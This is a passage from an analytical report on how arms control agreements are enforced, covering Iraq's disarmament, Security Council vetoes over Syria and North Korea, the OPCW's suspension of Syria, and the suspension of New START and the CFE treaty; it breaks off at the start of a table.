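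Koch and colleagues report that historians agree French or British military action would have succeeded quickly, probably because the outnumbered German troops would have withdrawn. Even Germany's generals expected France to respond. France had the most at stake and the stronger army, but it waited for Britain, which had less at stake and was looking for a reason to stay out. A German retreat might not have prevented the Second World War. Koch and colleagues doubt that anything short of a major war could have ended Hitler's ambitions while he remained in power. But a retreat would at least have kept German forces away from the French border for longer.

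### Iraq and the Security Council, 1991–1998

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The sanctions the council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait remained in force.

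At first the council was united behind the inspectors, and they needed its support. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons and no nuclear weapons programme. In June an inspection team acting on American intelligence surprised trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment, and took photographs until Iraqi guards fired into the air. Later that year armed Iraqis trapped a team in a car park for several days to stop it from taking away documents about the nuclear programme. The inspectors broadcast live from their bus by satellite, and Iraq eventually let them leave with the documents.

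Meanwhile Iraq was secretly destroying most of its undeclared weapons. This was itself a violation, because the ceasefire terms required supervised destruction, and it left Iraq without convincing proof that the weapons were gone. Iraq also continued to hide its past work on biological weapons until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Between 1992 and 1997 Iraq submitted five supposedly full and final accounts of its biological weapons, so inspectors had good reason to doubt the fifth.

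The council's members disagreed about what Iraq had to do before the sanctions could end. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first, while France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions in stages to reward progress. Koch and colleagues cite Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, who thought the original resolution's ambiguity on this point was its fatal flaw. Duelfer also said that France wanted access to Iraq's oil and arms markets, and that Russia wanted to sell weapons to Iraq again and recover the $7–9 billion it was owed for earlier ones.

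A better reason for easing the sanctions was the harm to ordinary Iraqis, who suffered most as imports fell from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year. In 1995 the UN Security Council created the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other relief. By 2000 imports had reached $13.7 billion. Iraq also used the programme to reward its friends. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam gave French, Russian and Chinese officials, among others, oil vouchers that they could resell at a profit.

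Some members also suspected that Washington would never agree to lift the sanctions. Roberts notes that American leaders hinted that the sanctions would stay even if UNSCOM found Iraq free of banned weapons, and would end only when Saddam had gone. This weakened enforcement by giving France and Russia a principled objection to a policy they already disliked for commercial reasons. It also gave Iraq less reason to disarm, if the sanctions would continue whether or not it complied. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA and later another UN inspectorate in Iraq, recalled that Iraq made concessions when it saw a chance of getting the sanctions lifted.

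In October 1997 Iraq accused American inspectors of spying and expelled most of them. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated their return in February 1998, in a deal that had diplomats accompany the inspectors. Iraq blocked inspections again in October, gave in under threat of attack in November, and then introduced new restrictions. On 15 December the two inspectorates reported on the previous month. The IAEA said that Iraq had cooperated as much as necessary, but UNSCOM said that Iraq had made any progress impossible. Governments could therefore cite an official UN report whether or not they wanted to act.

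The next day the United States and Britain began a 70-hour bombing campaign against Iraq without a new decision by the council. Some observers questioned the timing because the House of Representatives was then considering whether to impeach President Clinton. The bombing seriously damaged Iraq's missile programme, but its effect on other weapons was unclear. The inspectors, who had left just before it started, could not return for almost four years. Koch and colleagues, who generally favour firm responses, call the operation counterproductive. When the council set up a new inspectorate in December 1999, China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained, and Iraq refused to let it in.

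### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration feared that Iraq might pass weapons to terrorists, and it threatened to invade. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. Inspectors returned that month, and Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages.

In January 2003 Blix told the council that major questions remained about nerve gas, anthrax and chemical bombs. Inspectors had found some undeclared chemical rockets and two types of missile that had flown farther than allowed in tests. In February the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of banned nuclear work. The United States and Britain believed that Iraq still had large stocks of chemical and biological weapons. On 20 March they invaded with Australia and Poland, although most UN members opposed the invasion.

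They were wrong about the stocks. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its banned weapons, mostly in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam had intended to rebuild some of its weapons programmes after the sanctions ended. Saddam seems to have been secretive partly because he wanted Iran, Iraq's main enemy, to believe that the weapons still existed.

The mistake was understandable, because Iraq had lied repeatedly and could not account for weapons it had once had. But a gap in the records did not show that the weapons still existed. The gap was a good reason to keep inspecting, and the inspectors had been back for only four months. An invasion also requires much stronger evidence than an inspection. France and Russia had commercial reasons to doubt the American case, but their doubts about going to war were still justified.

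Iraq also shows the danger of doing too little. For almost four years it had no inspectors, the sanctions were being evaded, and its ruler hoped to have banned weapons again. Other countries were lucky that Iraq did not restart large weapons programmes then. Iraq readmitted the inspectors only when an invasion seemed likely, so pressure did help. With hindsight, the best policy in March 2003 was to continue the inspections and keep up the threat of invasion. That would have been difficult, because an invasion force cannot wait in the desert indefinitely, and the Security Council had already failed to stay agreed on how much pressure to apply.

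### Are agreements between two parties easier to enforce?

Koch and colleagues examined both cases in a 2018 study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They asked the same twelve questions about each of four disputes. The questions covered the violator's government and motives, whether it had accepted the agreement freely, how easily it could hide violations, how other states responded, and whether the violator cared more about the outcome than those states did.

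| Case | How the violator accepted its obligations | Who had to enforce them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1935 | Under duress, after losing a war | Mainly Britain and France | Open rearmament |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1993 | Willingly | The United States | The Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Under duress, after losing a war | The UN Security Council | Secret disarmament, then invasion |
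| North Korea, 1992–2009 | As a temporary expedient | The United States, its partners and UN bodies | A nuclear-armed North Korea |

Koch and colleagues conclude that unequal stakes may matter most, which fits the details of the German and Iraqi cases well. They also conclude that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce, because the only dispute that ended well was also the only one with just two parties. America's allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation, and Koch and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that these allies would have spent six years insisting on its demolition if the decision had been partly theirs.

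This second conclusion is plausible, but one success is weak evidence for it. The radar dispute also differed from the others because the radar was impossible to hide, the Soviet Union had joined the treaty willingly, and its new leader wanted better relations with the West. Any of these differences might explain the success just as well as the number of parties does. The INF Treaty also had only one enforcer, yet it collapsed a year after the study appeared. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that American leadership did not secure North Korea's compliance either, even under a 1994 agreement with only two parties.

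All four cases in the study involve cheating, and none includes a coalition that held together. Some coalitions do hold together. In 2025, for example, Britain, France and Germany jointly began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran.

The institute has long been sceptical of arms control, and a US Defense Department agency funded the study. The recommendations reflect this scepticism by replacing Reagan's motto "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust". But Koch and colleagues also criticise the 1998 bombing and call the price of the 2003 invasion "enormous", so the study does not simply argue for force.

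A state that enforces an agreement alone can decide faster and avoids quarrels with partners, but it bears the whole burden. It also doesn't have to convince anyone else before it acts. That was an advantage at Krasnoyarsk, where the evidence was sound. But in 2003 the United States and Britain relied on wrong evidence when they invaded Iraq without convincing most other governments.

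## What happens when the violator or its protector has a veto?

Few governments can invade a violator, and many of those that could would want the UN Security Council's approval first. But any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto a response, even when a treaty's own organisation has found a violation. *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (Acton, 2009) calls enforcement, and the consensus it requires in the Council, the main weakness of the system meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

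### The route to the Security Council

A nuclear case begins with IAEA inspectors, who ask the state to explain any discrepancies they find. Small ones, such as a plant's records differing from what inspectors saw, usually go no further. According to UNIDIR, inspectors report more serious anomalies to the Director General. These include refusals of access and discrepancies involving enough material for a bomb. The case can then go to the Board of Governors and on to the Security Council.

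Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a complaint goes straight to the Security Council. Chemical weapons cases have an extra stage, in which the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can ask a state to correct a violation. If the state doesn't, the Executive Council can recommend action to the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all members, which can restrict the state's rights or bring a grave case to the Security Council.

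| Body | Members | Votes needed for a decision on compliance | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | A majority of those voting | No |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Two thirds of all members, or 28 | No |
| OPCW Conference of the States Parties | 193 | Two thirds of those voting, if consensus fails | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes, any of the five permanent members |

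The effect of an abstention depends on the body. In the OPCW's Executive Council, it works like a vote against, because the threshold is a share of all members. In the OPCW's conference, it doesn't count. A permanent member of the Security Council can abstain to let a resolution pass without supporting it. Permanent members can also vote on sanctions or force in their own cases, because the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from some votes on settling it peacefully.

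A single state can block a case before it gets that far. The suspected state can keep inspectors off its territory. Meetings that work by consensus also give every state present a veto. In 2010 the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference called on North Korea to return to compliance but did not mention the open cases against Iran and Syria. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, point out that Iran and Syria were at the conference and North Korea was not.

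The Security Council does not have to act on a referral. In 2011 the IAEA board referred Syria over the suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China opposed serious measures, and the Council took none. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) argues that the IAEA must refer non-compliance without undue delay, but a faster referral would not have changed Russia's or China's position.

### Syria in the Security Council

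In August 2013 a suspected sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The United States threatened air strikes on the government of Bashar al-Assad, which was fighting a civil war. As The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts, American and Russian pressure then led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its declared arsenal, and the strikes did not take place. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed during the war. Russia could support this disarmament because it did not endanger Assad.

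The Security Council endorsed the deal in September 2013. It also decided that if Syria failed to comply, or if anyone used chemical weapons there, it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. But any measure would need a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014. The OPCW set up one team to establish whether attacks had happened and another to look into gaps in Syria's declaration. The convention already provided for challenge inspections, but members feared that using them would be too politically risky. Neither team had a mandate to say who was responsible for the attacks.

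In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify the attackers. The investigation blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks and the Syrian army for four, by Wunderlich and colleagues' count.

Russia's support ended when the investigators blamed its ally Syria. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the first attacks the investigators had attributed to Syrian forces. In April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed a resolution that condemned the attack and demanded Syria's cooperation. The investigation's mandate was due to expire in November. Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October, two days before the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more proposed extensions in mid-November. The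 last would have extended the mandate by only 30 days, and 12 of the Council's 15 members voted for it.

Russia said the investigators' methods were poor, and it had a point, since they had not visited Khan Shaykhun. It supported an alternative extension of their mandate that would have made them revisit their conclusions, but the proposal won only four votes. As a result, nobody had a UN mandate to identify the attackers.

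Some governments bypassed the Council. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. This did not prevent an attack on the town of Douma a year later, in April 2018, after which the United States bombed Syria again, together with Britain and France. Both times, the strikes came before OPCW investigators had confirmed the attack. Wunderlich and colleagues note that this did little to strengthen the OPCW's authority.

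### Moving the decision to the OPCW

Britain and its partners then took the question of blame to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against and maintains that the convention does not allow this.

In April 2020, the new team reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine dropped on the hospital. In July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind those attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed, with three members against and nine abstaining. Abdulghany's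 *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* reports that Syria met none of the demands in time.

In April 2021 France, on behalf of 46 countries, asked the conference to suspend Syria's rights. The motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before. Syria lost its vote, the right to stand for the Executive Council, and the right to hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and all its duties under the convention continued.

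L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, which is fair because Syria lost only one vote out of 193 and its allies kept theirs. A government fighting for survival was unlikely to give up its remaining weapons to get that vote back. In 2023 the OPCW still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

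The 2018 decision mattered more than the suspension because it kept investigations going. In January 2023 the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma. Findings like this gave governments grounds to impose their own sanctions, and a French-led group of countries was already publishing the names of people and companies connected with Syria's programme. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in 2014, but in 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto either, set up a body to collect evidence for future trials.

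The OPCW's members could not order other states to stop trading with Syria, authorise force or send the case to the International Criminal Court. They also could not get their investigators into Syria against Assad's wishes, so the investigators had to work with interviews, documents, satellite images and samples that others had collected.

Moving the decision to the OPCW also divided an organisation that had usually worked by consensus. Wunderlich and colleagues describe a dilemma for members that want to defend the convention. If they use its procedures, they deepen the split, but if they don't, violators may conclude they can go unpunished. Russia also lost influence when, in November 2023, it failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council, whereas no vote can remove it from the Security Council.

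### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let OPCW teams visit suspected sites, take samples and interview people who had worked on the weapons. As with the Soviet biological weapons programme, openness came only after a change of government.

The teams' findings confirmed their earlier doubts. AP (2026) reported that Assad's government had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more. In June 2026 Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions. In August OPCW staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction on Syrian soil since 2014. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents and was holding 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000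 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would stay suspended until it had completed everything demanded of it in 2020. It had still not done so by late June 2026, when 19 of the OPCW's 26 outstanding issues were unresolved. But the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), a decision the conference adopted in November 2025, had already authorised the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 countries sponsoring the proposal. Syria now wants to end the other exceptional measures too. In November it asked for a timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

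Restoring the rights early was sensible. The suspension was meant to produce cooperation, and by 2026 it was penalising a government that was cooperating. Keeping it would have weakened the incentive to cooperate, as the open-ended sanctions on Iraq did. The drawback is that OPCW members waived a condition they had set themselves. The 2025 decision states that it creates no precedent, but the next suspended state will probably cite it.

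### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its inspection agreement until 1992. Within months, IAEA inspectors found that its account of the plutonium it had separated did not match their findings. North Korea refused a special inspection. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, writes that the IAEA board left the word "non-compliance" out of its first resolution, in February 1993, to avoid escalating the dispute. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty anyway. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, although China voted against.

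China could not block the referral, but it could have vetoed sanctions. The Council took over a month to agree on a resolution, which only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the first referral.

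From 2006 to 2017, China and Russia voted for increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea. The 2017 resolutions banned North Korean coal exports, which had earned the country $1.2 billion in 2016, and required other countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019. China disliked North Korea's tests enough to allow this. Enforcement was weaker, though. According to Mutalov, neither China nor Russia seriously considered sending all the workers home.

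In December 2017 the Council also said it would restrict oil supplies further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in 2022, and the United States proposed the restriction. Russia and China vetoed it, their first veto of sanctions on North Korea. As with Syria in 2013, the Council had promised to respond to a future violation, but the promise did not determine how its members voted.

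After Russia invaded Ukraine, it began to depend on North Korean ammunition. A UN panel of experts, which had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009, was documenting this trade. The panel's mandate needed renewing every year, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained.

The sanctions themselves have no expiry date, so they are still in force. Russia cannot end them alone, because the United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution lifting them. Russia and China have proposed that the sanctions expire unless the Council votes to renew them, which would let either country end them with a veto. The Syria investigation and the North Korea panel were vulnerable to a veto because they needed renewal. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran arranged for sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep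 them lifted, so that a veto would help bring them back.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team to monitor the sanctions. Russia can't close it with a veto, but it has no UN mandate and relies on its members' intelligence. Mutalov expects such groups to struggle for legitimacy among states that had no part in creating them. The old panel included experts from Russia and China, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

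### Do permanent members and their allies always escape?

In 2022, Robert Hughes, who works on treaty verification at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, looked for a wider pattern by comparing large and small cases under each of the three treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | Smaller case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Cuba's accusation in 1997 that the United States had spread a crop pest | The secret Soviet weapons programme |
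| Chemical Weapons Convention | Missed deadlines for destroying old stockpiles, by the United States, Russia and Libya | Syria's weapons and attacks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | South Korea's undeclared experiments | Iraq's weapons programme |

Hughes found that large violations led to the response written in the treaty, while small ones led only to consultation and cooperation, regardless of the treaty's terms. The violator's identity mattered in every case, and permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were practically immune from punishment.

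The first finding is hard to separate from the second. The United States and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council and South Korea is a US ally, so the mild responses to the smaller cases may have had more to do with who was involved than with the size of the violation. Libya was neither a permanent member nor an ally of one, and the OPCW was just as patient with it, which is some evidence that size matters. Cuba's accusation may not have involved a violation. The United States denied it, and a meeting of the treaty's members could not reach a definite conclusion.

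The responses to the large violations also followed the treaties only loosely. No government took the Soviet biological programme to the Security Council, although the Biological Weapons Convention allows it. The Council ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991, three months before the IAEA board found non-compliance. OPCW members spent years creating new bodies to deal with Syria before they used the Chemical Weapons Convention's own procedure against it.

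The second finding has more support, at least inside the Security Council. No permanent member has ever let the Council punish it. Their allies are less safe, because a permanent member protects an ally only as long as it considers this worthwhile. China, for example, accepted 11 years of growing sanctions on North Korea, a case that Hughes did not include.

Outside the Security Council, even a permanent member can face penalties. In March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions under its own law. These measures did not prevent another poisoning with a similar agent in Russia in 2020, which Western governments also blamed on Moscow. The six cases in this report were chosen to illustrate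 different kinds of violation, so they can't establish how often powerful states escape penalties, but they suggest looking for exceptions outside the Council.

There is also a case for the veto. The UN's founders wanted to keep the organisation out of a war against a great power, which an order to use force against Russia or the United States could start. A veto can also stop the Council from acting on bad evidence, although majority voting will often do the same. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France voted against an investigation, but the proposal would have failed even without their vetoes because only Russia and China voted for it.

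## Does suspending an agreement punish the violator?

An injured state that cannot get a response through the Security Council can still suspend its own treaty duties, which requires no vote. Suspension seems fair, because Arden can hardly be expected to respect a launcher limit that Belmark has broken, but it might not harm Belmark.

### What treaty law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. FCDO (1980), a British government publication, gives the convention's text. Article 60 allows suspension in response to a "material breach". A party commits one if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

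This definition depends on the importance of the rule and does not mention the size of the violation. Having ten launchers too many could be a material breach of a treaty that exists to limit launchers, even if they made no military difference.

In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one side lets the other end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more members, the other parties can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either between themselves and the violator or among all parties. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", which is most plausible in disarmament, where each state gives up weapons because the others do. Dunworth considers this a high threshold. She adds that governments may be reluctant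 to end a multilateral weapons treaty even when the law allows it, because the treaty protects a common interest.

No neutral body has to confirm the breach first. A state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after 12 months, either side can request a conciliation commission, but its recommendations are not binding. States have rarely accepted compulsory judgement in disputes about weapons. If an injured state had to wait for a court, it might have to comply with a treaty for years while its rival ignored it. The drawback of not requiring neutral confirmation is that a violator can also invoke a breach by accusing its victim.

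Suspension is easily confused with withdrawal and countermeasures. A state that withdraws leaves the treaty for good, usually under an exit clause that requires notice but no violation. In a countermeasure, a state breaks one of its own obligations to make a violator comply, which the law excuses if the measure is proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Dunworth gives the example of a dispute over an air services agreement, in which a tribunal ruled in 1978 that the United States had not acted wrongly in taking action against French flights after what the United States considered a French breach. She is less certain that the law permits countermeasures under every arms control treaty, especially one that bans the use of a weapon on humanitarian grounds.

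| | Suspension for breach | Withdrawal | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require a violation? | Yes, a material breach | Usually not | Yes, but not necessarily a material one |
| What does the violator still owe the state that responds? | Nothing under the suspended provisions | Nothing, once the notice period ends | Everything it owed before |
| How does the old arrangement return? | The parties resume performance | They negotiate again, or the state rejoins | The violator complies and the other state lifts the measure |

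### Why suspension can reward the violator

Under the convention, suspension releases "the parties" from their duties to each other. If Arden suspends the launcher treaty because Belmark has 140 launchers instead of the permitted 100, Belmark's extra launchers become legal for as long as the suspension lasts. Belmark no longer has to hide them and can build more. It can also turn away Arden's inspectors, so Arden loses one of its best ways of counting Belmark's launchers.

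Whether this hurts Belmark depends on how it ranks a world without the treaty. The table gives invented values for two versions of Belmark, one that wants the treaty to last and one that would prefer it to end.

| Situation | Value to a Belmark that wants the treaty | Value to a Belmark that dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Belmark cheats while Arden complies | 10 | 10 |
| Both comply | 6 | 3 |
| No treaty | 3 | 6 |

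Suspension moves Belmark from the first row to the last. The Belmark that wants the treaty gets 3 instead of the 6 it could have had by complying, so the prospect of suspension may deter it. The other Belmark would have preferred to go on cheating while Arden complied, but even after being caught it gets 6, twice what it would have got by complying. It also avoids the blame for leaving the treaty, as Russia did when the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty.

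Catching a violation doesn't tell Arden which of these two governments it faces, since both do best by cheating in secret. Arden has to judge how much Belmark values its restraint, which depends partly on what Arden would do without the treaty. The last row looks much worse to Belmark if Arden has a launcher factory ready to start than if Arden's parliament hasn't funded one.

### New START: the accused party suspends first

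New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. In some of them, the host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the American Journal of International Law.

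The two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to inspect a site. Russia promptly exempted all its facilities from inspection, using a clause on temporary exemptions, and said that American travel and visa restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the clause covered only particular problems at particular sites, and that Russian inspectors were welcome. In November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to begin, citing poor relations.

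In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in non-compliance for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the commission meeting. Neither charge was about the number of weapons, and Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The Russian foreign ministry rejected the finding. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the ministry ruled out any concessions until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy".

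The United States could have made a case for suspending the treaty itself. A former Senate arms control specialist, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), said that Russia's conduct "effectively defeats the object and purpose" of New START, which is close to the wording of Article 60. But President Putin acted first, announcing on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation. A week later, Russia gave formal notice and stopped sending data.

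The Russian foreign ministry said that the United States was the one in material breach. It argued in part that American support for Ukraine threatened Russian security and so contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble. This argument is weak because New START limited nuclear weapons and did not regulate help to third countries. The ministry also accused the United States of exceeding the numerical limits, which would have been a material breach if true. Washington denied it, and no neutral body ruled on either side's claims. Russia promised to respect the limits anyway and to keep giving notice of missile launches.

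Washington declared Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid, so in its view Russia was still bound. It then took countermeasures, which the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes. On 30 March it withheld its twice-yearly data on American nuclear forces. On 1 June it stopped most notifications about the location and status of weapons, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and said it would provide no telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit in test flights. It continued to observe the treaty's limits and, under older agreements, to give notice of launches and major exercises. It told Russia about the countermeasures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied.

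Russia did not resume inspections or data exchanges. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows that this weakened verification. Satellites can help count missiles, but they could not provide all the information about warheads that the treaty's declarations and inspections had. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. But Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times, so the department could not determine whether Russia had complied. It did not judge the violations a threat to national security. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits, but it refused to discuss American concerns about them.

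Critics thought the response far too mild. *Next Steps in Arms Control?* (Dodge, 2025), from the same institute as Koch and colleagues' study, argued that the United States should also have responded outside arms control, by contributing to Russia's defeat in Ukraine. In a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee to the secretary of state, Mast (2026) complained that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia exploited it.

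The committee's complaint is only partly convincing. In March 2023 the United States had 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 below the limit, so the limit was not yet constraining it. Ending the limit would have let Russia legally add warheads when the United States was not trying to add any. Dodge has a better point, because the countermeasures put little pressure on Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's conditions for resuming participation were that Washington stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. The United States was withholding nothing that mattered as much to him.

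### After the limits expired

New START had a fixed end date, and the parties had already used their only extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires" (NTI, 2026). The treaty ended on 5 February. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed that day to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which had stopped in 2021.

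The next day Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno explained the American position to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He quoted Iklé's 1961 article on the importance of consequences and called the treaty's expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" (DiNanno 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). This was an exaggeration, since the State Department had found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits. He had stronger grounds for saying that the treaty covered none of China's weapons and left out Russia's shorter-range ones. The United States now wants a new treaty that covers both Russia and China, and says it is free to expand its forces in the meantime.

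Russia is free to do so too. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that the two countries could deploy hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said after the treaty expired that Russia would keep to the old limits if the United States did. An American official said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to *State Department Official*, a February news report.

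Talks had not started by late November 2026. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to negotiate. On 20 October his spokesman called for urgent talks, while the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no two-way dialogue with Washington, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). A month later Ryabkov said a meeting of the Russian, American and Chinese leaders in China could be a starting point, but there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

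### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990 by the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. By 2007, member countries had eliminated more than 80,000 of these weapons under the treaty, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Russia suspended its participation that year. It wanted NATO members to ratify an updated version of the treaty, which they refused to do while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

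NATO members kept meeting their obligations for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States stopped giving Russia data under the treaty and stopped accepting Russian inspections, and most of its allies did the same. They continued to apply the treaty among themselves and with its other members, but Russia did not return to it.

In 2022, Russia launched a large-scale invasion of Ukraine, another party to the CFE treaty. *Statement on the Norwegian suspension of the CFE treaty* (Karlsen, 2023) recounts that Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November. The same day, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". *NATO suspends European Conventional Armed Forces Treaty after Russia's withdrawal* (Kyiv Independent, 2023) reports that they called it "unsustainable" to observe a treaty that Russia did not.

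The United States suspended its duties towards every other party, including its own allies, from 7 December. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2023) justified this by a "fundamental change of circumstances", which the Vienna Convention treats as a separate ground from material breach. This choice makes sense because Russia was no longer a party, so the others could not suspend their duties in response to a Russian breach. A state cannot invoke a change of circumstances that it caused by breaking its own obligations to another party. That rule would not be a problem for NATO, but it would be for Russia, which had also claimed a change of circumstances over New START.

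An American official also gave a political reason, telling the Wall Street Journal that doing nothing would send the wrong signal (TASS 2023). The suspension gave NATO more freedom to place forces near Russia. It could hardly punish Russia, because Russia had stopped observing the treaty 16 years earlier.

### Did anyone change course?

| Step | What the state wanted | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|
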